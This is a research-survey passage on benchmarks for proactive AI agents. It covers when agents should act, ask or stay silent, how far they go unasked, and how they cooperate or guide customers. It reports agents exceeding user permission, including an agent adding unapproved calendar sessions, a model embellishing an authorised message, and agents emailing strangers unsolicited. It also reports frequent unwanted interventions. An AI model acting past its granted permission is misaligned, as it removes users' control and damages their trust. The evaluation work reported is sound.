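| GPT-5.5 | 68.7% | 75.4% | 37.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.1% | 58.6% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 72.9% | 63.0% | 17.0% |
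| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2% | 65.5% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 33.8% | 18.5% | 8.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 67.4% | 64.4% | 7.4% |

Models that did well on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding also tended to do well at the Emergent and Critical moments, with average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86. The average correlation for Recovery was only 0.51. Kimi K2.6 outperformed GPT-4o on every standard test in the comparison but passed slightly fewer Recovery triggers.

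Of 1,079 failed Recovery replies from eight models, 44% ended with a generic closing remark and 45% repeated something the assistant had already delivered. GPT-4o's failures were mostly generic closing remarks, while GPT-5.5's were mostly repetition.

GPT-5.5's lead on Recovery is less certain than it looks in the table, because another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, wrote the rules and judged the replies. In a smaller sample, GPT-5.5 came first with all three judges tested, but its lead was 25.5 percentage points with GPT-5.4 as the judge, 8.2 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 5.0 points with Kimi K2.6.

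Harfi and colleagues also checked whether people want this kind of help. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the scoring rule for each Recovery trigger and had it answer again. Raters preferred the new reply in 80% of the 144 comparisons that didn't end in a tie. The researchers conclude that models fail at Recovery out of habit, not because they lack the ability. But each rule was written for its specific trigger and told the model what kind of contribution would count, so the model had much less to notice on its own. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people like the replies, but weaker evidence that the model could have thought of them without the rule.

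### Asking now for what a later task needs

An agent sometimes has to ask a question now to meet a later need. Suppose a user hates crowded events but has never said so. An assistant that handles several ordinary requests without asking about such preferences may later accept an invitation to a noisy party while the user is offline.

Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Now, Use Later*, built a benchmark with 20 simulated users who have 284 hidden preferences between them. In the first phase, the agent helps a user with everyday tasks and can ask anything, but the user never volunteers the preferences. In the second phase, the user is unavailable, and the agent faces tasks where the right choice depends on those preferences.

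The eight models Wu and colleagues tested made the right choice in 15% to 24% of the later tasks by default, and in 82% to 97% when the researchers told them the relevant preference. The models could use the information well, but they had not obtained it.

Encouraging the models to ask about lasting preferences helped little. When the instructions explained that such questions could be worthwhile, six of the eight models still asked almost nothing, and the best score was 32%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Wu and colleagues then required one such question per session. Seven models complied, but only 6% to 10% of their questions matched a hidden preference.

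The design partly explains that low hit rate. Each user has about 14 preferences on the list, and the researchers chose ones that a sensible assistant wouldn't assume. A question about anything else counts as a miss, even though a real person might find it valuable. The design less easily explains why most models almost never asked questions, even after learning that they could.

### Silent changes and unstated requirements

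Two other benchmarks from 2026 cover longer jobs. *VibeLifeBench* (2026), from Xiaohongshu Dots Studio and Evolvent AI, tests the newest models of any benchmark in this group. Its 200 tasks, such as planning a family trip or following a dispute with a landlord, last a median of 29 simulated days. Of the 7,453 scheduled events, 1,483 are changes that happen without any notification. For example, an airline's system may start listing a flight as delayed, and the agent finds out only if it decides to check the booking again while working on something else.

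Other needs are present from the start but unstated. For example, a user is planning a trip to Japan with their parents. The mother's passport expires too soon for entry, and the father has to carry insulin. The user mentions neither, so the agent has to work them out from background material.

A program awards points by checking what the agent did and what records it left. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 32.5 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.5 with 30.1. The other five models scored between 21.1 and 27.5. Pass rates on the pro-activeness checks ranged from 16.0% for Kimi K2.6 to 33.6% for Claude Opus 5. These pass rates are approximate because the researchers sorted the checks by keywords in the checks' names.

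The overall score also depends heavily on record-keeping. Almost no model passed the checks that require a lasting record linking one stage of the task to the next. The models may all share a weakness, or the checks may require a kind of record that a reasonable assistant wouldn't think to keep. Claude Opus 5 is also older than Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which could perform quite differently on these tasks.

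*π-Bench* (2026) separates taking the initiative from finishing the job. It simulates five professionals, including a pharmacist and a law trainee, who each bring the agent 20 tasks in a row. The requests leave out requirements that the agent could infer from files and earlier sessions, or discover by asking. If the agent does neither, the user eventually supplies the missing requirement. The proactivity score is the share of requirements that the user did not have to supply:

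*proactivity* = (met without asking + discovered by asking) / all hidden requirements

An agent scores 60% if it meets two of a task's five hidden requirements, asks about a third and waits for the user to explain the other two. A separate completeness score measures how much of a checklist the finished work satisfies.

| Model | Proactivity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.0% | 65.6% |
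| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.5% | 67.6% |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 58.4% | 52.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 43.1% | 61.6% |

Kimi K2.5 did respectable work once the user had stated every requirement. Seed2.0 Pro discovered more requirements on its own but produced worse results. The gap between completing the work and finding hidden requirements was widest in tasks about running legal cases and handing them over. In these tasks, models completed 84.1% of the checklist on average but met or discovered only 38.1% of the hidden requirements. They could draft the document, but the user had to point out what a colleague would still need to take over the case.

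Memory of earlier work improved the models' initiative more than their final results. Removing related earlier sessions lowered proactivity by 9.5 points on average and completeness by 2.5.

### Is a planted problem only a search task?

Researchers planted most of these needs and decided in advance what would count as meeting them. A critic could object that the agent is only searching for what they planted. Taking the initiative includes deciding that it is worth looking, and an instruction to find a problem makes that decision for the agent.

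This objection applies most strongly to PROBE, because every case contains a problem and the agent has to report one. Still, the agent must search without a description of what it is looking for, unlike in an ordinary search. GPT-5-mini's scores collapsed when it had to use search tools, which suggests how much harder it is to look for an unspecified problem. PROBE therefore measures a skill that initiative requires, but not whether an agent would use that skill without an instruction.

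The other designs leave more of the decision to the agent:

| Test | What the agent knows about its job | What hides the need | Is doing nothing ever right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROBE | It must report a problem | The evidence is among about 79 similar documents, often in several of them | No |
| PARE | It should watch for chances to help | The need emerges from events and from what the user does | On many turns, but not for a whole scenario |
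| ProactBench | Only what the conversation contains | The user reveals one detail at a time | Not at the scored turns |
| Ask Now, Use Later (default) | Nothing about asking ahead | Preferences come up only if the agent asks | No, some questions are always worth asking |
| VibeLifeBench | It has a long task to manage | Some changes trigger no notification | Yes |

ProactBench and the default version of Ask Now, Use Later hide the purpose of the test best, so they are the hardest to dismiss as search tasks. But they cover only a narrow kind of initiative. In ProactBench, for example, the user has just written a message, so the agent never has to decide whether to start a conversation.

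Hiding a need also means removing accidental clues. If the important emails in PROBE were longer than the rest, an agent could find them without understanding them. Pasternak and colleagues wrote irrelevant documents of similar length, then revised the process until GPT-5 could not solve sample cases from such patterns alone, though they used only five cases for this check. Wu and colleagues kept each later task only if an agent that knew the preference usually chose correctly and one that didn't know it usually failed.

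These precautions don't address a second part of the objection, that a fixed answer excludes other good ideas. A large set of generated documents could well contain two meetings that clash by accident, and an assistant in PROBE that noticed the clash would get no credit for reporting it. A low score can therefore mean that the agent found nothing, or that it found something the designers had not planned.

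A test like PROBE would be more convincing if the tester also gave the agent the same documents with an unrelated request, such as summarising last week's meetings, and checked whether it mentioned the unanswered IT ticket. An agent that reports the problem only when told to look for one can search but doesn't take the initiative.

The tester could also include cases with no problem. Suppose a serious problem arises on 5 of 100 working days, and an agent catches two of the five. If it also raises a false alarm on 10% of the other 95 days, its user will receive nine or ten false warnings along with the two real ones.

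## When taking the initiative is unwelcome

An assistant that sends two real warnings and ten false ones finds problems, but its user may soon switch it off. A test that counts only helpful acts can't detect this fault, so it gives the top score to an assistant that interferes constantly.

### Precision, recall and false alarms

Suppose a tester observes three assistants at the same 100 moments in a working week, and the user wants help at 20 of them. The constant assistant offers help every time. The selective one makes 30 offers, and the user wants 15 of them. The silent one never offers anything. Three measures describe their behaviour:

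- Recall is the share of moments when the user wanted help at which the assistant offered it.
- Precision is the share of the assistant's offers that the user wanted.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of moments when the user wanted nothing at which the assistant made an offer anyway.

| Assistant | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| Selective | 75% | 50% | 19% |
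| Silent | 0% | No offers to judge | 0% |

If the tester keeps only the 20 moments when the user wants help, the assistant that always offers help scores 100% on both recall and precision, and the tester can't calculate a false-alarm rate. The assistant's unwanted offers all occur in the other 80 moments.

Models from 2024 behaved much like the constant assistant. *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports results on the 233-event test set built by Lu and colleagues. GPT-4o had 98.1% recall and 48.2% precision, and GPT-4o mini had 100% recall and 35.3% precision. The 51.9% "false alarm" rate listed for GPT-4o in the same table is the share of its offers that were unwanted, or one minus precision. By that definition, the selective assistant's rate would be 50% instead of 19%, so false alarm rates can be compared only between papers that define them the same way.

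### Cases in which doing nothing is correct

A good no-action case gives the agent an apparent reason to step in and a better reason not to. *ProAct* (2026), which tests a system for face-to-face interaction, has 30 cases that call for action and 10 "negative traps". The designers made each trap by changing a case that calls for action just enough to make silence correct. For example, if an assistant should remind someone to take their medicine at noon, a matching trap could show them taking it at 11:55.

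Pairing cases also prevents an agent from scoring well with a fixed habit. *AgentAbstain* (2026) has 263 pairs of tasks, and in each pair the agent should act on one task and hold back on the other. Its main score counts a pair only if the agent gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts gets half the tasks right but none of the pairs. However, these tasks start from a user's request, so they test whether an agent knows when to refuse or stop, not when to leave someone alone.

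*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes proactive tasks in which the user makes no request. The agent operates a simulated phone and sees the time, the place, the screen and a log of the user's past behaviour, then has to act, ask or stay silent. The right choice in the same situation can depend on the user, because one might order coffee every morning on reaching the office and another might not.

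Chen and colleagues report separate rates for acting when action is warranted, staying silent when it isn't, and stopping after the user says no. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate for acting, 70.8%. Qwen3.5-397B had the highest rate for staying silent, 73.7%, but acted in only 31.8% of the cases that called for it. Of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 20 failures on these tasks, 12 were unwarranted interventions, four were missed chances to help, three were mistakes in operating the phone, and one was persisting after a refusal.

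In *HALO*, Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 20 people judge 8,000 responses from ten newer models. Each scenario is a series of events, and the agent may look through apps, files and a database before deciding what to do. The judges accepted a response that did nothing if that was right at that point. The table shows five of the models, and each figure is a share of all that model's responses.

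| Model | Did nothing | Wrongly did nothing | Acted too early | Went too far | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30.1% | 7.4% | 10.5% | 7.0% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 31.8% | 6.8% | 10.9% | 8.4% | 69.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 3.6% | 0.9% | 21.4% | 14.6% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.9% | 0.1% | 27.6% | 19.3% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.4% | 0.0% | 25.4% | 19.8% | 55.1% |

Qwen3.8-27B never failed to act when it should have, but only because it almost always acted. Comparing the two Gemini models shows the downside of intervening more often. At 623 moments that both models faced, Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened 28.9 percentage points more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. It gained 5.9 points from interventions that the judges accepted, but lost 20.7 points by intervening when they would have accepted silence.

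Across all ten models, 61.2% of the rejected responses came too early or went too far. The designers decided how many of the moments called for restraint, and the figure depends on that choice, so it is not an estimate of how often assistants overstep in daily life. Only one person judged each response, and the judges had similar backgrounds. The simulation also reset after every response, so it did not test how people react to repeated interruptions.

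Developers could report restraint outside benchmarks too. Bui and Evangelopoulos argue that anyone who claims a coding agent is proactive should state how often it chose to stay silent, along with what it was watching and how it filtered its ideas.

### The act-or-wait threshold

An agent can rarely be certain whether its user wants help, so it needs a rule for how confident to be before acting. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described such a rule in LookOut, a scheduling assistant for Microsoft's email program Outlook. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something. Based on that estimate, it waited, asked, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

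The rule compares the expected utility of acting and waiting, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the user. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the help. Then:

*value of acting* = *p* × u(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(act, unwanted)

*value of waiting* = *p* × u(wait, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(wait, unwanted)

Let *b* be the benefit of acting instead of waiting when the user wants help, u(act, wanted) − u(wait, wanted). Let *c* be the cost of acting instead of waiting when they don't, u(wait, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted). Acting is better when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, which happens when:

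*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

Suppose help is worth 1 if the user wants it and −0.5 if they don't, and waiting is worth 0 either way. The agent should help if the chance that the user wants help is above 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or one third. At 50%, helping is worth 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 on average, so the agent should help. At 20%, helping is worth 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, so it should wait.

The threshold depends on the user's situation. If the user is concentrating so hard that an unwanted interruption does 2 units of harm, the threshold rises to two thirds. If they are in such a hurry that missing wanted help does 1 unit of harm, *b* is 2 and the threshold falls to one fifth.

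The agent can also ask first. A question delays help that the user wants, but it is usually less annoying than an unwanted action. Suppose asking is worth 0.8 if the user wants the help and −0.1 if they don't. Asking is then better than waiting when 0.8*p* − 0.1(1 − *p*) is above zero, which is when *p* is above one ninth. Acting is better than asking when *p* is above two thirds. The agent should therefore wait when *p* is below 11%, ask when it is between 11% and 67%, and act when it is above 67%.

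Asking isn't always a safe compromise. If it were worth only 0.6 when the user wants help and −0.4 when they don't, it would never be the best choice. The agent would do better to wait when the probability that the user wants help is below one third, and act when it is higher.

LookOut also did less when it was less sure. If it couldn't work out a meeting's time from the message, it showed the user the right week of the calendar and left the rest to them. It waited before offering help, too, because Horvitz had found that people wanted more time before an offer when the message was longer.

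A tester can use the same utilities to score the three assistants in the earlier example. The constant assistant gains 20 for the help its user wanted and loses 40 for the 80 unwanted offers, for a total of −20. The selective assistant gains 15 and loses 7.5, for a total of 7.5, and the silent one scores 0. The F1 score combines precision and recall but does not account for how harmful an interruption is.

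Fu and colleagues applied a version of the rule to language models. Their agent estimates both the probability that the user needs help and the probability that they would accept an offer. It speaks only if the second is at least:

*cost of a false alarm* / (*cost of a false alarm* + *probability of need* × *cost of a miss*)

With penalties of 0.5 and 1, the threshold is one third when the need is certain and one half when the need is 50% likely. The full system, which adds training and some extra reasoning in close cases, reached 77.1% precision and 98.9% recall.

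The rule may have contributed little to this result. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues used only thresholds, with uncalibrated probabilities, meaning that the model's probabilities did not match how often events happened. A fixed threshold of one half gave an F1 score of 80.7%, compared with 70.3% for the threshold that varied with need. The formula can make decisions worse if the agent's probabilities are wrong.

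### Timing in real computer use

*ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses records of real computer use to test whether models can tell when someone wants help. Volunteers, mostly students, let a program capture their screens once a second for more than 500 hours in total. The researchers divided the recordings into 28,528 events, each a stretch of time in one window, and 7,222 of these involved a language model such as DeepSeek or Gemini. They treated turning to a language model as a sign that the person needed help.

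The model sees the previous five minutes of activity and answers yes or no when asked whether the person needs help now. The researchers left out easy cases, such as periods when nobody was using the computer, and chose no-help moments that resembled those when people did seek help. The table shows four models without special prompting. The last row is a calculation for a program that always answers yes. It assumes that about half the test moments called for help, as the scores imply.

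| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.4% | 60.8% | 81.1% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59.3% | 55.5% | 93.4% | 69.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 54.9% | 52.7% | 96.2% | 68.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 54.7% | 85.7% | 66.7% |
| Always yes | 50% | 50% | 100% | 67% |

The four models' F1 scores were hardly better than that of a program that always interrupts. Accuracy separates them more clearly, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was the best at recognising when to stay quiet. All four are well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

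The even split also makes interrupting look more reasonable than it would be at work. Suppose an agent knows only how often help is needed, and uses the threshold of one third from the earlier example. It should always act if half of all moments call for help, but always wait at the rate in the full recordings, where only about a quarter of events involved a language model.

Real data also proved better for training. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose to 74.0% after training on 741 real examples, but only to 62.1% with the same number of invented ones. People use AI in bursts, with several requests close together and then a long gap, and a language model asked to imagine a user's behaviour spread the requests much more evenly. Tang and colleagues measured this with a burstiness score:

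*B* = (σ − μ) / (σ + μ)

Here μ is the average gap between requests and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps. The score is −1 for perfectly regular requests and approaches 1 for extreme bursts. It was 0.787 for the real users and 0.166 for the imagined ones.

Opening a chatbot is only indirect evidence of when someone would welcome an unrequested offer, though. A student who asked DeepSeek a question might have been irritated by an offer a minute earlier, and a student who struggled on alone might have been grateful for one. Nobody in the study received an offer, so the data can't show how they would have reacted.

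### How far the agent goes

An agent can be right about the need and the moment and still do too much. Intervention depth describes how far it goes unasked, and Oh and colleagues distinguish three levels. If Priya, the office manager from the earlier example, needs a visa, her assistant could:

- prepare, by collecting the forms without showing her anything or changing anything;
- suggest, by showing her a completed application for review;
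- execute, by submitting the application and paying the fee without further confirmation.

Even at the same level, permission can be narrow. In one HALO scenario, the user had authorised a message that said only "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B sent exactly that. Claude Opus 5.5 had read the same restriction but added a name, a location and a request for Saturday morning, and the judge ruled that it had gone too far.

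Proactivity-Gym (Oh et al., September 2026) scores depth separately from the quality and timing of the work. Its ten scenarios contain 124 tasks in total, and each scenario lasts seven to ten simulated days. Every scenario has three versions with different users. The Reviewer wants to approve changes first, the Planner allows preparation within a task, and the Operator delegates certain actions completely.

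In one scenario, a user named Jordan asks whether a monitor really costs £150. A good agent finds that Jordan's laptop also needs a £10 cable and prepares a plan to buy both. The Reviewer version of Jordan requires the agent to get approval even to save the plan in a connected app. The Planner version lets it save the plan but not buy anything, and the Operator version has already authorised the £160 purchase.

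The next morning, Jordan has 20 minutes free. Reviewing the purchase takes ten minutes and discussing the warranty takes 20, so Jordan doesn't have time for both. Orders close at noon, but Jordan can add the warranty within 30 days, so the agent should bring up the purchase now and put off the warranty. Some tasks call for no action, because the opportunity has passed or somebody has already dealt with the matter.

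Oh and colleagues calculate three main scores:

- Capability, from 0 to 100, combines automatic checks with the ratings of LLM judges. It covers whether the agent found the need and did the work well, at whatever depth it chose.
- Timing is the share of runs in which the agent gave the urgent task priority and explicitly postponed the other one.
- Depth is the share of tasks on which the agent went as far as that user wanted and no further.

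The evaluation covered nine models in up to three harnesses each, with 90 runs for each of the 23 combinations. The table averages each model's results across its harnesses.

| Model | Capability | Timing | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.1 | 51.7% | 52.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.0 | 16.7% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.7 | 17.8% | 51.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44.5 | 3.7% | 46.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 20.5 | 0.2% | 42.1% |

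The timing scores understate how well the agents prioritized. Across all combinations, agents chose the right task to do now in 44.3% of runs but explicitly postponed the other in only 10.8%. An agent that dealt with Jordan's purchase and left the warranty for Sunday without saying so would score zero. The harness also affected the scores. Claude Opus 5 scored 41.1% on timing in Claude Code and 62.2% in OpenClaw, an open-source harness.

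Depth hardly distinguished the models. Qwen 3.5 2B, a very small model that did little useful work, scored only about ten points below Claude Opus 5. A mismatch can also mean the agent did too little. When the user had delegated an action completely, the agents failed to make a valid attempt at it 77.2% of the time, and even Claude Opus 5 failed 46.0% of the time. In HALO, by contrast, doing too much was the main fault. Whether agents seem too bold or too timid therefore depends partly on how often a test gives them permission to act.

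Oh and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning in the main runs, which may have lowered the scores. When they gave GPT-5.6 Sol the highest reasoning effort in the Codex harness, its capability rose from 50.0 to 58.9 and its timing from 10.0% to 17.2%, but its depth barely changed. They didn't report the same comparison for Claude Opus 5.

### What thirty people thought

Oh and colleagues also asked 30 people to judge written scenarios, most of them based on the test. In three of these, an agent's unrequested work competed with something the user was doing. In one, the agent could write up the user's work history for a future job application. Doing so immediately would use up the AI allowance the user needed for an application due that day, while working overnight would use the next day's allowance.

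Participants accepted correct help that competed with their current work in 26.7% of cases. They accepted work done in idle hours in 97.8% of cases, even though it contained mistakes they would have to fix the next day. Participants were asked slightly different questions in the two cases, since for the idle-hours work they were asked whether they would use the flawed work or start from scratch. But when quality was the same, moving the work to idle hours still raised acceptance by 67.7 percentage points.

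Participants still favoured overnight work in 64.4% of choices when immediate help needed only ten minutes of review and threatened no deadline, so competition for resources was not the only reason to prefer idle hours. One participant who preferred immediate help pointed out that people cannot correct an agent that goes wrong while they sleep.

For the questions about trust, participants read four logs, each covering a week, in which the agent's work was always correct. The logs differed in whether the agent respected the user's wishes about approval. In one, a language student asks the agent to get confirmation before adding any review session to the calendar. The agent asks first on Day 2, but on Day 4 it adds a session and reports it afterwards.

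Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent that had respected the user's wishes went against them, and rose by only 1.27 points when an agent returned to respecting them. In a log with one lapse in the middle, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, although participants rated the agent's final action 4.71 for appropriateness. These averages cover needless requests for approval as well as unapproved acts. One participant wrote, "I stopped trusting it after it asked the user again twice".

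LLM judges seemed much more forgiving. They rated Claude Opus 5 at 4.25 out of 5 for trust, although it chose the right depth on only about half the tasks. Across the test, their trust ratings correlated at 0.70 with capability but only 0.23 with depth. Oh and colleagues conclude that the judges confuse trust with good work.

The evidence for this gap is indirect, because the people and the LLM judges rated different material. In the four logs that people rated, the work was always correct, so the agent's respect for the user's wishes was the main thing that could affect their trust. The LLM judges read runs in which the quality of the work varied enormously. Having the LLM judges rate the same four logs would show how much of the gap remains when the material is the same.

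The study also had only 30 participants, 24 of them students, and all used language models at least four days a week. They imagined being the user in each scenario and had nothing of their own at stake, so the results are better evidence of which faults people say they would mind than of how they would treat an assistant they had used for months.

### Is obedience part of pro-activeness?

Under Wooldridge's definition, initiative counts as pro-activeness only if it serves the agent's design objectives. If one objective is to respect Priya's limits, an assistant that submits her visa application without permission has failed at pro-activeness. But a failing result alone would not show that it noticed the need, found the right forms and completed them correctly. An assistant that never noticed she needed a visa would also fail, and its developer would need to fix a different problem.

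Obedience alone is also weak evidence of initiative, since an assistant that does nothing never exceeds its permission. It is better treated as a separate requirement that determines whether initiative is acceptable. Oh and colleagues score obedience separately but propose combining capability, timing and trust in a weighted sum, which could let an agent make up for unapproved acts by doing better work.

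Participants in the study chose between an agent that respected the user's wishes about approval but left the work incomplete and one that completed the work but ignored those wishes. When the user required approval, participants chose the obedient agent 68.3% of the time. When the user had delegated the task completely, they chose it only 15.0% of the time, preferring the agent that did better work but asked unnecessarily. Participants therefore treated a rule against unapproved acts more as a limit than as one quality to weigh against others, although they chose the agent that broke it nearly a third of the time.

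Obeying an instruction sometimes requires understanding its purpose, because instructions don't cover every situation. Someone who tells an assistant never to interrupt a meeting would presumably still want to hear that their house was flooding. Working out what an instruction is for takes the same skill as recognising an unstated need. Even when the user allows an agent to take initiative, other people may not welcome it. For example, the AI Village's agents sent unsolicited emails to strangers.

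A tester can score separately whether an agent does useful work and whether it stays within its permission, and still report how often it did both on the same task. The joint figure can't be worked out from the separate scores. If an agent does useful work on 60 of 100 tasks and stays within its permission on 50, it may have done both on as few as 10 tasks or as many as 50.

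## Social ability: cooperating and negotiating with others

A user can give an agent permission to act but can't make anyone else cooperate with it. Priya's assistant may have full authority to organise the office move, but it still has to agree a price with the removal company and persuade a busy colleague to clear a desk.

Wooldridge distinguished social ability from exchanging data because an agent that needs help from others has to work out what they want, negotiate with them and sometimes do things it would not otherwise do, such as paying them.

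### Three social demands

Tests of social ability make at least three different demands:

- Sharing work. Everyone has the same goal, and the agents have to divide the job, pass on what the others need and fit the results together.
- Guiding. Another person wants the same result but controls part of the environment, so the agent has to explain what to do and find out what happened.
- Bargaining. The other side would prefer a different result, and the agent has to reach an agreement that still serves its user.

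Two assistants that split the inventory for Priya's move are sharing work. An assistant that talks her through reconnecting a desk phone is guiding, because it can't touch the cables. One that agrees a price with the removal company is bargaining. An agent can do one of these well and fail at another. For example, one that accepts every suggestion may be easy to work with but overpay the removal company.

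### Sharing work in a team

*MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) tests teams of agents in six scenarios. In four, the agents share a goal: writing a research proposal, building something in the video game Minecraft, diagnosing a faulty database or writing software. The other two are a bargaining game and Werewolf, a party game in which a few players secretly try to eliminate the rest.

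The benchmark has three main scores. The task score rates the team's final result, using fixed rules in some scenarios and an LLM judge in others. The coordination score averages a language model's ratings of the team's communication and planning. The milestone score tracks intermediate results, such as a first complete outline of a research proposal. A language model monitors the run, notes when the team reaches a milestone and records which agents contributed. If there are *N* agents and *M* milestones, and agent *j* contributes to *n*ⱼ of them, then:

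*milestone score* = (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n*_N) / (*N* × *M*)

This formula penalises division of labour. If four agents split ten milestones, with one agent working on each, and reach them all, the score is 10/40, or 0.25. If all four contribute to every milestone, the score is 1, the same as for a single agent that reaches all ten alone. Zhu and colleagues found that the milestone score fell as they enlarged a research team from one agent to seven, and they saw this as an expected effect of more complex collaboration. But the formula alone would lower the score of a larger team that divided its work perfectly.

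The coordination score has a different weakness. These are the results for the coding scenario, with both scores out of 100:

| Model | Task score | Coordination score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 65.10 | 66.30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.10 | 67.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.90 | 67.24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.60 | 74.40 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.50 | 76.20 |

In coding, the better a model's teams did at the task, the lower their coordination score. In Minecraft, Llama 3.1 70B had the highest coordination score, 75.00, but a task score of only 0.21. The two scores matched more closely in bargaining, where GPT-4o mini came first on both, and in Werewolf, where Llama 3.3 70B did. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a model's underlying ability matters most. Five models are too few to establish how the two scores are related, but the coding and Minecraft results show that a judge can rate a team's communication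 and planning highly even when the team produces poor work.

The researchers also compared four ways of organising a team on the research task. In a star, one planner assigns all work and collects the results, while in a tree, a chief planner delegates to other planners. In a graph, agents talk to one another directly, and in a chain, each agent passes its decision to the next. The graph gave the best results overall, with the star close behind on task score. The tree used a lot of text and had the lowest task and coordination scores. In a separate comparison of planning methods, having several agents discuss the plan did worst.

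*CoCoBench* (2026) tests teams of agents with simulated bodies and scores their coordination by what they do. Averaged over all the models tested, task success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four, and the coordination score fell from 0.68 to 0.63.

### Replacing apps with agents

In Gaia2's Agent2Agent scenarios, the main agent loses direct access to apps on the simulated phone. It has to message an "app-agent", which carries out a sub-task with the app's tools and reports back. An app-agent acts only when the main agent calls on it. In the standard set-up, the same model plays both roles.

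The table compares each model's Agent2Agent score with its average on Gaia2's five core capabilities, where the model uses the apps itself. The comparison is rough because Agent2Agent uses only 160 of the 800 core scenarios.

| Model (2025) | Using apps directly | Working through app-agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 48.2% | 17.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet with thinking | 40.1% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5 (low) | 37.8% | 24.6% |
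| Claude 4 Sonnet | 37.6% | 27.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.0% | 20.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.3% | 9.2% |

The stronger models scored lower when they had to delegate, and GPT-5 (high) lost the most. Its slowness may have contributed, since the simulated clock runs while agents think. Llama 4 Maverick, a much weaker model, scored about the same whether or not it had to delegate. In a closer study of two models, Froger and colleagues found that Llama made fewer tool errors per step as they replaced more apps with agents, while Claude 4 Sonnet was no more successful for the same amount of computation. They suggest that splitting a job helps only if the main agent defines the sub-tasks well and both sides report reliably. Training on long solo tasks may also have left the stronger models with less to gain from delegating.

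They also tested teams that mixed the two models. An all-Llama team passed 8.5% of the scenarios and an all-Claude team passed 29.3%. The two mixed teams scored 16.2% and 18.3%, but the paper's table and text differ on which team had which score, so we can't tell whether the stronger model is more useful as the main agent or as the app-agents. Either way, using Claude in one of the two roles roughly doubled the all-Llama score.

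That improvement may come from better planning or fewer mistakes with the apps, so it doesn't show that Claude is better at working with others. The app-agents also have no aims of their own, so the main agent never has to persuade them to help.

### Guiding a customer through a repair

In many support calls, the agent knows what to do but only the customer can do it. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) simulates such calls to a telephone company. The agent can look up the customer's account and change its settings, for example to enable roaming. The customer, played by GPT-4.1, has a simulated phone and can read its status bar, restart it or switch off airplane mode.

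Suppose a customer abroad reports that mobile data isn't working. Roaming is disabled on the account, and the phone is in airplane mode. The agent can enable roaming itself, but it won't learn about airplane mode unless it asks the customer to look at the phone. It then has to explain how to turn airplane mode off and check that this worked. At the end, a program tests whether the connection works. Each of the 114 tasks combines two to nine such faults.

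Agents generally did better with one simulated customer, a patient 41-year-old office administrator who follows clear steps, than with another, a 64-year-old retired librarian. The librarian gets flustered, doesn't know terms like "VPN" and volunteers no information.

GPT-4.1 solved 34% of these telephone tasks in a single attempt, compared with 74% of retail tasks and 56% of airline tasks in which the customer could only talk. Those tasks differ in other ways too, so the researchers also ran the telephone tasks without a customer, giving the agent a written summary of the problem and control of both the phone and the account. The success rate rose by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and by 25 points for o4-mini, another OpenAI model. The agents could therefore solve many problems that they couldn't guide a customer through.

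The gap probably overstates how hard the guiding was, partly because the written summary told the agent what would count as success, which it would otherwise have had to work out. The simulated customer also made errors serious enough to prevent success in three (6%) of the 50 conversations that annotators checked. The rates were higher for airline tasks (13%) and retail tasks (12%), where written instructions alone controlled the customer's behaviour. An error rate of 6% is too low to explain a gap of 18 or 25 points by itself.

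In a third condition, the researchers gave the agent the correct list of actions but left the phone with the customer. Both models did better than in the normal test, so working out the repair was also part of the difficulty. Success was close to zero when a task needed more than seven actions.

Newer models have nearly solved these tasks. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists scores of 99.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 98.9% for GPT-5.4. Having to guide a customer lowers Claude Opus 4.6's score by at most 0.7 points, since it couldn't score above 100% without a customer. But with scores this close to 100%, the test can no longer rank the strongest models. The tasks combine faults from 15 groups and the code is public, so developers may have trained on very similar problems.

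Helping the customer by voice is harder than by text. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, has a spoken version with the same kinds of task. The best voice agent scored 30% in August 2025 and 67% in April 2026, while the best text agents scored about 85%. In an article introducing the voice test, Sierra reports that calls most often go wrong when the agent has to confirm who the customer is, because it can't recover after mishearing a name or an email address.

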